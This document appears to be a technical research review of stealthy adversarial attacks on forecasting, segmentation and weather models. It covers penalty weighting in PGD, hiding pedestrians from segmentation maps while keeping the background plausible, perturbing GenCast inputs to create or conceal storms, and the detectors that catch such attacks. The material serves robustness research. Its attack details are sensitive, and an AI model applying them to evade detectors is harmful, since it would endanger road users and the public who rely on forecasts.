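*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) treats stealth as a hard constraint. The attacker falsifies a forecasting model's input series to maximise the model's squared error, but may use only signals that do not raise the detector's false-alarm rate. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026), which deals with tampering in training data, instead optimises an adjustable combination of two objectives, damage and the risk of detection.

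A hard constraint suits an observer with a fixed alarm threshold, because all outputs under the threshold are equally safe for the attacker. But it is awkward to enforce, because PGD's projection step works on the input, which the attacker controls, and has no equivalent for the output. The attacker would have to find the nearest perturbation whose output satisfies R ≤ ρ, and for a neural network the set of such perturbations can have almost any shape.

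Penalties are easier to compute, and attackers can adjust the weight until the limit holds. Dang-Nhu and colleagues minimised ‖δ‖ + c·φ for several values of c and chose the final value so that ‖δ‖ stayed within their input budget ε. Their c multiplies the attack term, so a large c has the effect of a small λ.

But some compromises cannot be reached with any weight λ. Suppose the only possible outcomes (A, R) are (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0). The middle one has the lowest total only if 6 + 6λ is less than both 10λ and 10, which would require λ to be both above 1.5 and below 0.67. An attacker who instead minimises A subject to R ≤ 7 gets the middle outcome.

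The effect of λ is easiest to see with a single number. Let u be the rise in a forecast, let the attacker want a rise of 6 °C, and let R be the squared change. The objective (u − 6)² + λu² has its minimum at

u = 6 / (1 + λ)

The rise is 5.5 °C with λ = 0.1, 3 °C with λ = 1, and about 0.5 °C with λ = 10. As λ goes to infinity, the attack disappears.

That limit depends on R. A penalty on change returns the output to the original prediction, while the Mahalanobis distance moves it to the average. If R is zero across a whole range of outputs, as with the physical limit b, a very large λ makes the penalty act as a hard constraint that keeps the output inside that range, and A still determines where in the range it falls.

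As λ goes to zero, the attack approaches the best value of A that the budget allows, but even a tiny λ can give a different result from λ = 0. Models usually have many more inputs than the attacker has targets, so many perturbations may reach τ exactly. With λ = 0 they are all equally good, and the result depends on where PGD starts. A very small positive λ makes the most plausible of them the exact minimum, although PGD may never reach it in practice because such a small penalty hardly affects its steps.

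Deng and colleagues observed such a trade-off with their input penalty. They compared five sets of weights for different components of the input, from fine detail to broad patterns. The set that kept the altered input closest to the original and best preserved its patterns in space and time also produced the forecasts furthest from the target.

### When the two gradients disagree

PGD moves along the combined gradient ∇A + λ∇R. For a small step of size α, A changes by about

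−α (‖∇A‖² + λ ∇A·∇R)

If the dot product ∇A·∇R is positive, the gradients of the two terms point in similar directions. If it is negative, the terms conflict, and A rises if λ exceeds ‖∇A‖² / |∇A·∇R|.

Using only the signs makes the effect of λ abrupt. Suppose there are two inputs, with ∇A = (−3, −1) and ∇R = (1, 2). The dot product is −5, so the gradients conflict.

| Penalty weight | Step | Change in A | Change in R |
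|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | (+α, +α) | −4α | +3α |
| 0.5 to 3 | (+α, −α) | −2α | −α |
| above 3 | (−α, −α) | +4α | −3α |

On this step, both terms fall only if the weight is between 0.5 and 3. Below that range the penalty has no effect, and above it the attack term has none. The gradients change from round to round, so a weight that balances them at the start may be useless later.

Attacks on classifiers face the same difficulty even without a plausibility term. To change a label, the attacker can lower the score of the correct label or raise the score of a wrong one. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, prove that these two aims are only partly correlated. Because probabilities sum to one, lowering the correct label's probability raises the total for the other labels, but the gain may be spread over all of them. Their attack therefore first lowers the correct label's probability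 and then, starting from the result, concentrates on raising the probability of the strongest competing label.

*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022) describes two earlier attacks that change their loss during the run. Ma and colleagues use only one of two terms for the first half, because otherwise a term with much larger gradients can dominate the whole search. Sriramanan and colleagues add a term for the squared difference between the attacked and original scores and reduce its weight to zero during the run. Both attacks change the loss to make success more likely. An attacker who wants a plausible output could also optimise in stages, but a last stage devoted to R might undo the effect of A.

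### A good loss value can hide a failed attack

A surrogate loss is useful only if improving it also brings the attacker closer to the real goal. In the single-number example with λ = 1, PGD can find the exact minimum of the objective and still raise the forecast by only 3 °C. The objective is 18 at that point, compared with 36 for the full rise of 6 °C. If the attacker gains nothing from a rise below 5 °C, the attack fails even though it has minimised the surrogate.

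Classifiers provide the clearest published examples. Attackers usually maximise the cross-entropy, on the assumption that a high value means success. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) show in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that even the true maximum may not produce a wrong prediction. With ten labels, for example, the correct one could have a probability of 0.11, another 0.09, and the remaining eight 0.10 each. The classifier is then still right, although the cross-entropy is 2.2. If the correct label instead has 0.49 and a wrong one has 0.51, the classifier is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.7. An attacker who maximises the cross-entropy will therefore prefer the first outcome, in which the attack fails.

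Liu and colleagues give an example from an actual attack on an image, in which two perturbations had the same budget. One reached a loss of 1.196 but failed, because the correct label kept a probability of 30% and the strongest wrong label got only 20%. The other reached a loss of only 1.057 but succeeded, because a wrong label got 57% and the correct label 35%.

Robey and colleagues propose maximising the margin instead, meaning the score of a wrong label minus the score of the correct one. The margin is positive exactly when that wrong label beats the correct one, so finding its true maximum would show whether a successful perturbation exists. Their attack runs a separate search for each wrong label and keeps the best result. AutoAttack, a standard collection of four attacks, was stronger on all nine robust image classifiers tested, by 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points, but it used 100 steps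 and five restarts, compared with 30 steps and a single start for their attack.

The guarantee applies to the true maximum, which PGD may not find. Suppose an attacker runs a single search on the largest margin. The margin for wrong label B starts at −0.2 and can gain at most 0.1 within the budget. The margin for wrong label C starts at −0.3 but can gain 0.5 through a different input. The search follows B because B is ahead, and stops at −0.1. A separate search for C would have reached +0.2.

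Defenders have a similar problem when they train a classifier to withstand attacks. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, studied when minimising a surrogate also minimises a two-class classifier's error under attack. They proved that no continuous surrogate guarantees this for every distribution of the data. Commonly used convex losses also fail a weaker requirement, called calibration, for several important types of model. Some surrogates do work under extra conditions, for example when the model can reach the surrogate's minimum. These results concern training, so they don't determine which objective an attacker should choose, but they show that a surrogate with a guarantee in ordinary classification can lose it once an adversary is involved.

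When an attack's loss includes a plausibility penalty, the total is a poor measure of success. It can be low because the attack barely changed the output, which therefore still looks normal. A study needs to report separately whether the attacker reached the goal and how plausible the result was.

### A failed attack can hide a fragile model

Researchers often measure a model's robustness by attacking it and counting how many predictions remain correct. This robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the model. Antoniou and colleagues measured how much it depends on the attack's loss. They attacked 25 image classifiers trained to resist attacks, always running 100 steps of PGD from the unaltered image and changing only the loss. They used cross-entropy, the margin, and a rescaled version of the margin called DLR, and then used all three in turn within a single 100-step run.

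| Model and dataset | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | All three in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang2019You, CIFAR-10 | 46.28% | 47.44% | 47.97% | 45.32% |
| Zhang2020Geometry, CIFAR-10 | 66.67% | 60.40% | 60.59% | 59.69% |
| Addepalli2021Towards_PARN18, CIFAR-100 | 32.90% | 28.10% | 28.23% | 27.67% |
| Engstrom2019Robustness, ImageNet | 32.64% | 32.64% | 33.16% | 29.96% |

The values are robust accuracies, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The second model looks six points more robust under cross-entropy than under the margin loss, but cross-entropy gives the stronger attack on the first model. Antoniou and colleagues concluded that nobody can pick the best loss for a given model in advance.

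Switching from cross-entropy to either the margin loss or DLR during the run beat using any one loss alone on all 25 models. With cross-entropy followed by DLR, robust accuracy was on average 1.39 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 2.29 points lower on ImageNet than with the better of the two alone. Switching between the margin loss and DLR barely helped, probably because their formulas are so similar. Switching seems to help when the losses lead the search to different places, since a perturbation that is stuck under one loss may still have a useful gradient under another.

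*MOS-Attack* (2025) treats eight losses as simultaneous objectives and analyses how they interact to select a smaller set of three. Liu and colleagues report that their staged attack is stronger than earlier methods and gives better results for the computation it uses.

Numerical error can also make an attack miss a perturbation that would fool the model. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) notes that PGD with cross-entropy frequently overestimates robustness and attributes part of the problem to rounding in the computed gradients. When a classifier is almost certain of the correct label, the gradient of the cross-entropy is close to zero, and limited precision can distort it. Rescaling the scores before computing the loss reduces the error.

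Comparing models is also difficult. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) criticises studies for using different models, implementations and amounts of computation, and notes that an attack can do well at one budget and badly at another. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) found that final loss values do not reliably show which model is more robust. The study recorded the cross-entropy during 20 steps of PGD on an ordinary model and two adversarially trained ones. The loss rose quickly for the ordinary model, which had almost no robust accuracy, but the mean final losses of the other two differed by only 0.052.

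All of these measurements come from image classifiers, and none includes a plausibility term. The closest evidence on inconspicuous attacks comes from *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which tests a detector that combines two scores to find altered images. The classifier and detector together had a robust accuracy of 68.5% when the attack targeted the combined score. When it targeted only one component, robust accuracy was 72.1% or 73.1%, so the defence looked somewhat stronger than it was. These differences are not much larger than the variation between runs, which was two to four points. Still, the same error could easily affect a test of plausible attacks. If the attacker's R measures something other than what the observer checks, the observer may catch the attack and wrongly conclude that the check would also stop an attacker who knew about it.

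## How can an attack hide a pedestrian without spoiling the rest of the picture?

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel of an image a label, such as "road", "car" or "person". An image of 1024 by 512 pixels gets 524,288 labels. A driver-assistance system can use the resulting map to find obstacles, and a surveillance system can use it to find people. For each pixel, the network computes a probability for every class and outputs the most probable class.

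An attacker who only wants the network to be wrong can maximise the cross-entropy, averaged over all pixels. A wrong label in an irrelevant patch of sky raises this average as much as one on a pedestrian, so the attack damages the whole map. The kind of damage depends on the loss. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Maag, Resner and Fischer, 2024) describes the predictions as "unrealistic and completely broken" when the attacker pushes each pixel towards the class that the network considers least likely. *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation* (Maag and Fischer, 2023) found many segments of different classes in such maps. When the attack only pushed pixels away from their correct labels, a few classes filled large connected areas, which is also implausible for a street scene.

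### Static and dynamic targets

To hide the pedestrians and leave everything else alone, the attacker has to choose a target label for every pixel. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (Metzen, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways to do this. It calls an attack inconspicuous if it doesn't make the people monitoring the system suspicious, at least at a cursory look. For segmentation, the output therefore has to look mostly as a person would expect. Both methods start from the network's own predictions, because an attacker doesn't know the true labels.

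With a static target, the attacker saves the predicted map from one moment and makes the network output it for every later frame. This suits a fixed camera. In one example, burglars rob a jewellery shop while the map continues to show only the background. The method is unsuitable for a camera in a moving car, where the scene keeps changing.

The dynamic target keeps the current prediction and removes only the pedestrians. Let ŷᵢ be the label that the network gives to pixel i of the unaltered image, and call every pixel without the label "person" background. The target tᵢ is then

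- ŷᵢ if i is a background pixel
- ŷⱼ if i is a pedestrian pixel, where j is the background pixel closest to i

If a woman stands on a pavement in front of a wall, the attack relabels the pixels of her shoes as pavement and those of her head as wall. Fischer, Kumar and colleagues had filled in pixels the same way shortly before, in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation* (2017), to make the result look more natural.

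The fill depends only on distance, so it can't recover what was behind the pedestrian. Leaving all other labels unchanged can also look odd. Cityscapes, the collection of German street scenes used in both studies, has separate classes for riders and bicycles, so an attacker who removed only the riders would leave upright bicycles in traffic with no one on them.

### Hiding pedestrians versus keeping the background

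Given a target map, the attacker minimises the cross-entropy between it and the attacked prediction. Metzen and colleagues split this loss into two parts, with a weight ω between 0 and 1:

J = (1/N) · [ ω · Σ ℓ(fᵢ(x + δ), tᵢ) over pedestrian pixels + (1 − ω) · Σ ℓ(fᵢ(x + δ), tᵢ) over background pixels ]

N is the number of pixels and ℓ is the cross-entropy for one pixel. Up to a constant factor, this is the general form A + λR with λ = (1 − ω)/ω. Setting ω to 0.5 weights all pixels equally.

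If pedestrians cover 1% of the picture, ω must be 0.99 for the pedestrian and background pixels to have equal total weight. Metzen and colleagues chose 0.9999, which in such a picture gives the pedestrian pixels about 100 times the total weight of the background.

The attack also sets a pixel's loss to zero once the network predicts the desired label with a confidence above 0.75, because the gradients from such pixels can counteract those from pixels whose predictions still need to change.

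Their perturbation was universal: a single δ has to work on any image. An attacker can therefore compute it in advance, without running the network on each new frame. To find δ, they took PGD steps along the gradient averaged over 1,700 training images with pedestrians. They built it from one repeated tile of 512 by 512 pixels so that it would not fit the training images too closely. They limited the perturbation to ε = 10 on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, a change that people notice only on closer inspection.

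Metzen and colleagues measured success with two percentages. The first is the share of pixels originally labelled "person" that get any other label under attack. The second is the share of background pixels that keep their original label. On the Cityscapes validation images, which played no part in computing δ, the two moved in opposite directions as ω changed:

| Weight ω | Pedestrian pixels hidden | Background pixels kept |
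|---|---|---|
| unweighted | 41% | 96% |
| 0.9 | 70% | 94% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 91% |
| 0.999 | 88% | 89% |
| 0.9999 | 92% | 86% |

An attack that preserves 86% of the background can still change many more labels than the attacker intended. If pedestrians cover 1% of a picture with 524,288 pixels, hiding 92% of the pedestrian pixels changes about 4,800 labels. Losing 14% of the background changes about 73,000, or about 15 for every label the attacker wanted to change.

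Much of this damage comes from using one perturbation for all images. When Metzen and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each image, the attack hid the pedestrians and preserved the rest of the picture almost perfectly. Fischer and colleagues, who also worked image by image, hid over 85% of pedestrian pixels and preserved over 97% of the background with a perturbation budget of about 10. When they applied the noise only to the pedestrians, it still hid most of the pedestrian pixels.

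Metzen and colleagues tested the static target under harder conditions than a fixed camera would present. They picked the label map of one arbitrary Cityscapes scene and tried to make the model predict it for images of different streets. With ε = 10, 91% of the predicted labels on validation images matched the target.

The static perturbation worked poorly on PSPNet, a segmentation network it had not been computed for. Measured as intersection over union (the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together), PSPNet's overlap with the true labels fell from 75.8% to 8.8%, but its overlap with the target was only 9.5%. An attacker who computes the perturbation on the wrong network may therefore get the kind of ruined map that the constructed target was meant to avoid.

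### Vanishing, fake and displaced pedestrians

Chen, Wang and Crandall (2021), in *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models*, start from the complaint that attacked segmentation maps are "often so damaged that it is easy to spot an attack". They propose three kinds of change:

- *Vanishing into the context.* The labels "person" and "rider" disappear. Each affected pixel gets the label that the network originally considered second most likely, because finding suitable neighbours by clustering took too long.
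- *Embedding fake labels.* The attacker takes the outline of a person from elsewhere and makes the network label that area "person".
- *Displacing objects.* The attacker removes the real pedestrians and adds fake ones in other places.

Chen and colleagues trained a second network, the generator, to output a perturbation for each image, instead of running PGD on every image. The perturbation may change each pixel value by at most 10. The main loss is the cross-entropy between the attacked prediction and the edited label map, apparently with equal weight for every pixel.

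A regulariser adds a second term. In general, a regulariser is an extra term that steers a solution towards some desired property, so one might expect it to be a penalty on implausible maps. Here, however, it gives the generator a second task, which is to predict the correct labels of the original image. The two tasks share most of the generator's layers, and the idea is that a network that has learned where the objects are will also produce better perturbations. The total is

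L = L_attack + 0.01 · L_labels

L_labels doesn't depend on the attacked output. Removing it reduced the share of successfully changed labels in the vanishing attack from 74.7% to 62.9% on Cityscapes and, on two other collections of street scenes, from 66.6% to 54.9% (BDD100K) and from 68.4% to 60.0% (Mapillary). The comparison shows that the regulariser makes the attack more effective, but Chen and colleagues don't report how removing it affected the other labels, so the comparison doesn't show whether the regulariser also makes the attack less conspicuous.

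The table below gives the results with the regulariser against an FCN-8s network, the same design that Metzen and colleagues attacked. The first number in each cell is the share of targeted pixels that changed as planned, and the second is the share of other pixels that kept their labels.

| Dataset | Vanishing | Fake labels | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 74.7% / 91.4% | 91.3% / 92.8% | 67.7% / 88.7% |
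| BDD100K | 66.6% / 97.1% | 68.7% / 92.5% | 66.5% / 90.6% |
| Mapillary | 68.4% / 96.4% | 78.7% / 88.6% | 56.1% / 85.4% |

Adding a person was easier than removing one on all three datasets. Chen and colleagues suspect that the generator can add a person without regard to the context, but has to fill the gap left by a removed person so that it matches the surroundings. Displacing a person requires both adding and removing, and had the lowest success rates. In their example, parts of the real pedestrians are still visible next to the fake ones.

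The generator in these tests had 4% as many parameters as the network it attacked. A generator with about twice as many parameters as the target raised the vanishing attack's success rate to over 96% on each dataset. The attack can therefore remove more than two thirds or three quarters of a pedestrian, but there is no figure for the share of other labels the larger generator preserved.

### Did anyone test whether the attacks are stealthy?

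Neither Metzen and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested whether people or an automatic check would notice anything wrong with their maps. Chen and colleagues argue that a vanished pedestrian is hard to notice if its pixels are labelled "car", because cars are common in such scenes. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. Metzen and colleagues were more cautious about their own results, writing that "closer inspection by a human would probably raise suspicion" because the predicted maps looked rather inhomogeneous.

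Both studies measured pixel agreement, which can differ from plausibility because it ignores where the changed pixels are. Changing 2% of the labels in a picture affects about 10,500 pixels. They would hardly stand out if they were spread thinly along the outlines of buildings, but they would be obvious as a solid block of "sky" in the middle of the road. The share of hidden pixels has a similar limitation. Metzen and colleagues count a pedestrian pixel as hidden whatever other label it gets, so a pedestrian-shaped patch of "sky" on the pavement would score 100%.

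Agreement also depends only on the winning label, although the network outputs a probability for every class. Suppose the network gives a pixel a 99% probability of being road, and the attack lowers this to 76%. The label hasn't changed, so the pixel counts as preserved. But its entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, rises from 0.06 to 0.55 if a single other class takes up the remaining probability. The attacker's loss doesn't prevent this, because it excludes pixels whose confidence is above 75%.

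Maag and Fischer built a detector that uses this kind of information. For each image, it averages the entropy, two other measures of uncertainty and the probability of each class over all pixels, then feeds these averages to a simple classifier. They trained the classifier on clean images and images altered by a different attack, then tested it on their own version of the dynamic-target attack. It classified up to 96.9% of the images correctly as clean or attacked, although the attack changed relatively few labels.

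In the later study, Maag and colleagues tested several attacks that delete one class, such as cars or pedestrians. For detecting these attacks, they reported areas under the ROC curve between 80 and 100 on one widely used network, DeepLabv3+. The area is the percentage chance that the detector scores a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would give 50. Detection was generally weaker for two newer networks based on transformers, which were also harder to attack.

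These results are evidence against the claim that the attack is stealthy, with some reservations. The accuracy figures use the best of 40 alarm thresholds, and a defender would have to find that threshold in advance. The 2023 study also allowed a perturbation of 25.5 on the brightness scale, more than twice the limit used by Metzen and colleagues. Most importantly, both studies assume that the attacker doesn't know the detector or doesn't attack it. An attacker who did know it could add the average entropy to the loss.

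The detectors did comparatively badly on the attack that fills the map with a few large, uniform areas. The network is often quite certain about these areas, so the uncertainty measures don't flag them, though a person would reject the map at a glance. The detectors may well catch the attack that removes pedestrians even when a person wouldn't notice it.

*Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2018) describes another check, which cuts random patches out of an image, segments them separately and compares the labels where the patches overlap. The labels mostly agreed on clean images but often disagreed on attacked ones, and the check separated the two almost perfectly. However, the attacks' targets were a picture of Hello Kitty, a single colour and a real street scene without cars, the last of which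 is what Metzen and colleagues call a static target. Xiao, Deng and colleagues didn't test an attack that hides pedestrians and leaves the rest of the current map in place.

### What a sequence of frames would reveal

Cameras in cars record video, so a map that looks fine by itself may not fit the one before it. A static target fails immediately if the car is moving, because the map stays the same while the view changes. It fits much better with a fixed camera, although anyone in the picture when the attacker saved the map would stay in the same place.

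A dynamic target follows the scene, but the pedestrian still has to disappear at some point. If the attack begins while someone is crossing the road, the label "person" vanishes abruptly from one frame to the next. Starting the attack before the pedestrian comes into view avoids this, but it still has to work in every frame. If it hides 92% of a pedestrian who covers 5,000 pixels, about 400 of those pixels are still labeled "person", and their positions may change from frame to frame.

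Some systems already combine frames. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020), a study of object detection in autonomous vehicles, notes that trackers delete an object only after a set number of frames without a matching detection, so they don't lose a pedestrian when the detector briefly misses one. If the limit is ten frames, an attack that lasts five won't make the tracker delete the pedestrian. A universal perturbation makes longer attacks easier because the attacker can add the same δ to every frame. However, a defender who averaged many frames might detect a fixed pattern over a moving scene.

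*AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) detects attacks on video by checking whether a network's outputs are consistent over time. It estimates how each pixel has moved since earlier frames, uses this motion to construct an artificial version of the current frame, and compares the network's outputs for the artificial and real frames. A large difference suggests an attack. Across several video tasks, the method detected more than 95% of attacked frames.

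For segmentation, Xiao and colleagues report separating clean from attacked frames perfectly, but the targets were again conspicuous: stripes, the lettering "ICCV 2019", and a map in which every class had been swapped for another. The swapped map moves with the scene, as a dynamic target does, so the detector evidently doesn't depend on a frozen output. A vanished pedestrian is harder to detect because so little of the map changes. If the comparison averages over all pixels, a pedestrian who covers 1% of the picture will barely affect the score.

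Any check of this kind also has to allow for ordinary flicker. *Frame-To-Frame Consistent Semantic Segmentation* (2020) shows that a network that processes each frame separately can label consecutive frames inconsistently even without an attack, so raising an alarm at every inconsistency would produce many false alarms. *Temporally stable video segmentation without video annotations* (2021) used a consistency measure based on estimated motion and verified in a user study that it correlates well with human judgement. Researchers could use such a measure, or a similar user study, to test whether people notice a vanished pedestrian.

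### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Recent segmentation attacks are more selective. Some use backdoors, which an attacker plants by tampering with the training data so that the model misbehaves only when a chosen trigger appears in the input. In *ConSeg* (2025), the trigger makes the network label one whole class as another. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) restricts the change to selected objects or to objects that meet some condition. This makes the attack harder to notice than the dynamic target, which removes every pedestrian in the picture, because one missing person at a busy crossing does not look suspicious the way a sudden absence of people does.

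But stealth in these two studies mostly concerns the input images rather than the label map the model produces. *ConSeg* requires that people can't see the trigger or the tampering in the training images, and that defences don't detect them. *Poisoning the Pixels* compares poisoned images with their originals using standard measures of image similarity.

*SegTrans* (2025) reports attacks that transfer substantially better from one segmentation model to another. Poor transfer was a weakness of the perturbation that Metzen and colleagues tried on PSPNet. The paper also describes how segmentation models hinder attacks by using the surrounding context to correct mislabelled objects. If they do, the intact background that makes a vanished pedestrian inconspicuous may also help the network find the pedestrian again.

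Other researchers try to cause as much damage as possible, because they use attacks to test or train models. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024) found that most of the leading robust models were far more sensitive to attack than earlier tests had suggested. The attack in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with pixels that the network classifies with low confidence and spreads to those it classifies with higher confidence, to disrupt the consistency of the map. Training on such examples made models more robust, but it's unclear how well this protects against an attack that preserves most of the map.

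With newer models, an attack may have less of the picture to preserve. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) attacks SAM3, which segments whatever a user indicates with a point, a box or a text prompt. If the user asks only for pedestrians, SAM3 labels nothing else, so there may be no labelled road or building around them that could look damaged.

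*Query-Only Prompt-Agnostic Attacks on Visual In-Context Learning* (2026) deals with models that draw their segmentation as a coloured image. One of its objectives pushes the area around the detected objects towards the background colour c:

L = 1/(3|R|) · Σ ‖yᵤ − c‖², summed over all pixels u in the region R

Here yᵤ is the colour that the model outputs at pixel u. This approach is similar to the nearest-neighbour fill but simpler, because it uses one colour for the whole region instead of a suitable label for each pixel. The loss has no term for the rest of the picture, so the attacker changes the input only within R. This limits changes to the output outside R but can't rule them out, because a network's output at one pixel also depends on the pixels around it.

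## When do manipulated weather forecasts look like real weather?

A learned weather model is a neural network that forecasts from patterns in past weather instead of solving physical equations. According to *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, such models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather, and predict the state of the whole atmosphere six or twelve hours ahead. For longer forecasts, they use each prediction as the next input. Google's GenCast is a diffusion model that works in twelve-hour steps. It starts each step with random noise and removes it over 40 rounds, guided by the two preceding weather states, to produce the next state. Different noise leads to a different forecast, so forecasters run the model several times to see the range of likely weather.

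An observer of these forecasts has a lot to check. Even at a coarse one-degree resolution, a GenCast state has 65,160 grid points and more than five million values, and a two-day forecast has four successive states.

### The attack on GenCast

Imgrund and colleagues build their loss from a region and a variable. One function selects the grid points in the region, and another turns the values there into a single number. Their example is the wind around London, between 51° and 52° north and between 1° west and 1° east. On a one-degree grid, that makes six points. The loss is

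A = −min √(u² + v²), with the minimum taken over the points in the region

where u is the eastward and v the northward wind. Minimising A raises the weakest wind in the area, so the attack can't succeed by producing a gale at one point while the others stay calm. This is direct optimisation, with no term for other variables or the rest of the globe.

All the restrictions apply to the input. Weather services merge measurements from satellites, ground stations, balloons, aircraft and ships into a single grid, a process called data assimilation. The attack adds its perturbation to this grid, for both of the states that GenCast starts from. For each variable, the perturbation must average zero over the grid, and its standard deviation σ must not exceed ε. The projection in each round of PGD subtracts the mean μ and, if necessary, shrinks the result:

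δ ← (δ − μ) · min(ε, σ) / σ

The largest ε in the experiments is 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error, which is the difference between a short-range forecast from the previous state and the state after assimilation. This limit is meant to represent what an attacker could do with a single satellite. About 100 weather satellites contribute data to the European weather centre ECMWF, so an average one accounts for roughly 1% of the total observation error. Imgrund and colleagues chose a lower figure to be cautious.

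A limit on the standard deviation allows larger changes at individual points than the same limit on the maximum norm. A perturbation concentrated at one of the 65,160 points could reach about 255 times ε. The constraint also doesn't require the altered values to obey physical laws. A real attacker would have to tamper with measurements before assimilation, a step the experiments leave out. White-box access is a more realistic assumption here than in many other fields, because the developers of many leading weather models have published them.

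The gradient is hard to compute because the forecast involves randomness and many rounds of noise removal. A two-day forecast takes four steps of 40 rounds each, and computing a gradient through all 160 rounds requires too much computation. Imgrund and colleagues approximated each step with two rounds, one starting at a high noise level and one at a low level. They drew new noise every time, so over 50 iterations of PGD the perturbation had to work for many different draws. When they used a single noise level instead, as in GenCast's training, the attack achieved only 59% of the original shift in wind, 72% of the shift in temperature and 34% of the shift in rainfall.

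### A hundred cities

The main experiment used 100 cities drawn at random from the 1,000 most populous urban areas, each paired with a random date in 2022. Separate attacks raised the forecast wind speed, temperature and 12-hour rainfall there by altering the weather states two days earlier. The measured shift was the median over five GenCast runs. A forecast counted as extreme if it departed from the seasonal normal by more than a threshold based on the top 1% of yearly maximum departures in the historical data.

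| Variable | Noise needed for an extreme forecast, on average | Average increase at the 0.25% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wind speed at 10 m | about 0.08% | 30.7 m/s |
| Temperature at 2 m | about 0.08% | 24.6 °C |
| Rainfall in 12 hours | below 0.05% | 221 mm |

Two earlier attacks on diffusion models, AdvDM and DP-Attacker, did not reach the extreme threshold for wind or rain within the same noise limit. Cities further from the equator needed somewhat more noise, but the amount stayed below the limit even for the most resistant locations.

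The increases in the last column are large enough that they would often reveal the attack. Adding the average temperature shift to an unaltered city forecast of 33 °C gives 57.6 °C, above the official world record of 56.7 °C. In Suez, 221 mm is several years' worth of rain. An attacker who only wanted to trigger a heat warning could have stopped at about a third of the noise limit. The experiment measured only the target quantity, so it doesn't show whether the rest of the map looked normal, even for the weaker attacks.

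### A cyclone, a heat wave and a hurricane

Imgrund and colleagues examined whole maps when they tried to conceal three real events. They altered the weather states two and a half days before each event's peak, when GenCast's unaltered forecast already showed the event correctly. The noise limit was again 0.25%.

Cyclone Amphan brought heavy rain and flooding to Bangladesh, India and Sri Lanka in May 2020. The attack minimised the predicted rainfall in a rectangle around the expected storm, and the altered forecast showed no rain there. The maps for the preceding hours were consistent with this, showing the storm releasing its rain over the ocean and weakening before it reached land. Imgrund and colleagues judged this development plausible.

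An attack on a forecast of the 2006 European heat wave minimised the predicted temperature in a rectangle that covered only the eastern part of the heat. The extreme temperatures disappeared there and in neighbouring areas. But the predicted temperature around the North Sea fell to between 5 and 10 °C, roughly ten degrees below that of an ordinary summer afternoon.

One attack aimed to move Hurricane Katrina, which struck near New Orleans in 2005, in the forecast. The loss rewarded weaker wind at the original landfall site and stronger wind at another place on the coast. The predicted path, traced by following the point of lowest air pressure, shifted to the new place even though the loss contained only wind. A displaced track can still have an odd shape, so the cyclone attack in *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (2025) also penalises departures from the original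 forecast.

### Why the results differed

Both attacks pushed the target quantity as low as they could, but only the lowest rainfall was believable, probably because rainfall has a natural minimum. Once the forecast for a region is dry, the attack can't lower it further, and dry regions are common on weather maps. Temperature has no such limit near its normal range.

If this explanation is right, rainfall should overshoot when the attacker raises it, because rainfall has no comparable maximum. The results for the 100 cities fit this prediction. How believable a manipulated forecast looks would then depend on the direction of the attack as well as the variable. For example, hiding a storm by removing its wind should be fairly safe for the attacker, since calm air is common, but to invent a storm, the attacker must decide how strong to make it.

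The Katrina attack set no upper limit on wind speed at the new site, yet its result looked reasonable. It may have helped that the attack had two goals, weaker wind near New Orleans and stronger wind at the new site. A storm that died out would have met only the first goal, while a storm that moved met both. In the historical data that GenCast learned from, hurricane-force wind on this coast comes with a deep low-pressure system, so moving the whole system was presumably the easiest way to move the wind. However, Imgrund and colleagues report only the storm's new path, so the displaced hurricane may have been much too strong.

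GenCast itself seems to have kept most of the relations between its outputs intact. The cooling spread beyond the rectangle, the pressure moved with the wind, and Amphan faded over several consecutive maps. The model generates each state to fit the two before it, which favours consistency from one map to the next. Such a sequence can still lead to weather that is far too cold for the season. Whittaker and Di Luca's heat-wave experiment had a similar outcome.

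These conclusions rest on three events, with one published result for each, and on the researchers' own impression of the maps. The events differ in variable, season, region and objective, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. Attacking the same heat wave with several objectives would be more informative. Imgrund and colleagues suggest targeting a specific temperature instead of the lowest possible one, but they didn't test this.

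A target temperature would probably help more with GenCast than it did in the example with two towns. The model in that example treated the towns separately, so the neighbouring town stayed at its old value, while GenCast changes the surroundings along with the targeted area. An attacker who aimed for 22 °C in the rectangle might therefore get an unremarkable summer day across the whole region. But the rectangle's average can match the target while some places inside it are too cold, and the target wouldn't directly control the places outside it.

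In the Amphan case, forecasters would also have had earlier forecasts of a strengthening cyclone and satellite images of it, so a new forecast in which it suddenly dissolved would at least have prompted questions. Imgrund and colleagues point out that weather services also issue new forecasts continually, so the attacker would have to keep up the manipulation until someone acted on it. Their chi-square test of the altered inputs rarely detected the attack, but it didn't examine the forecasts.

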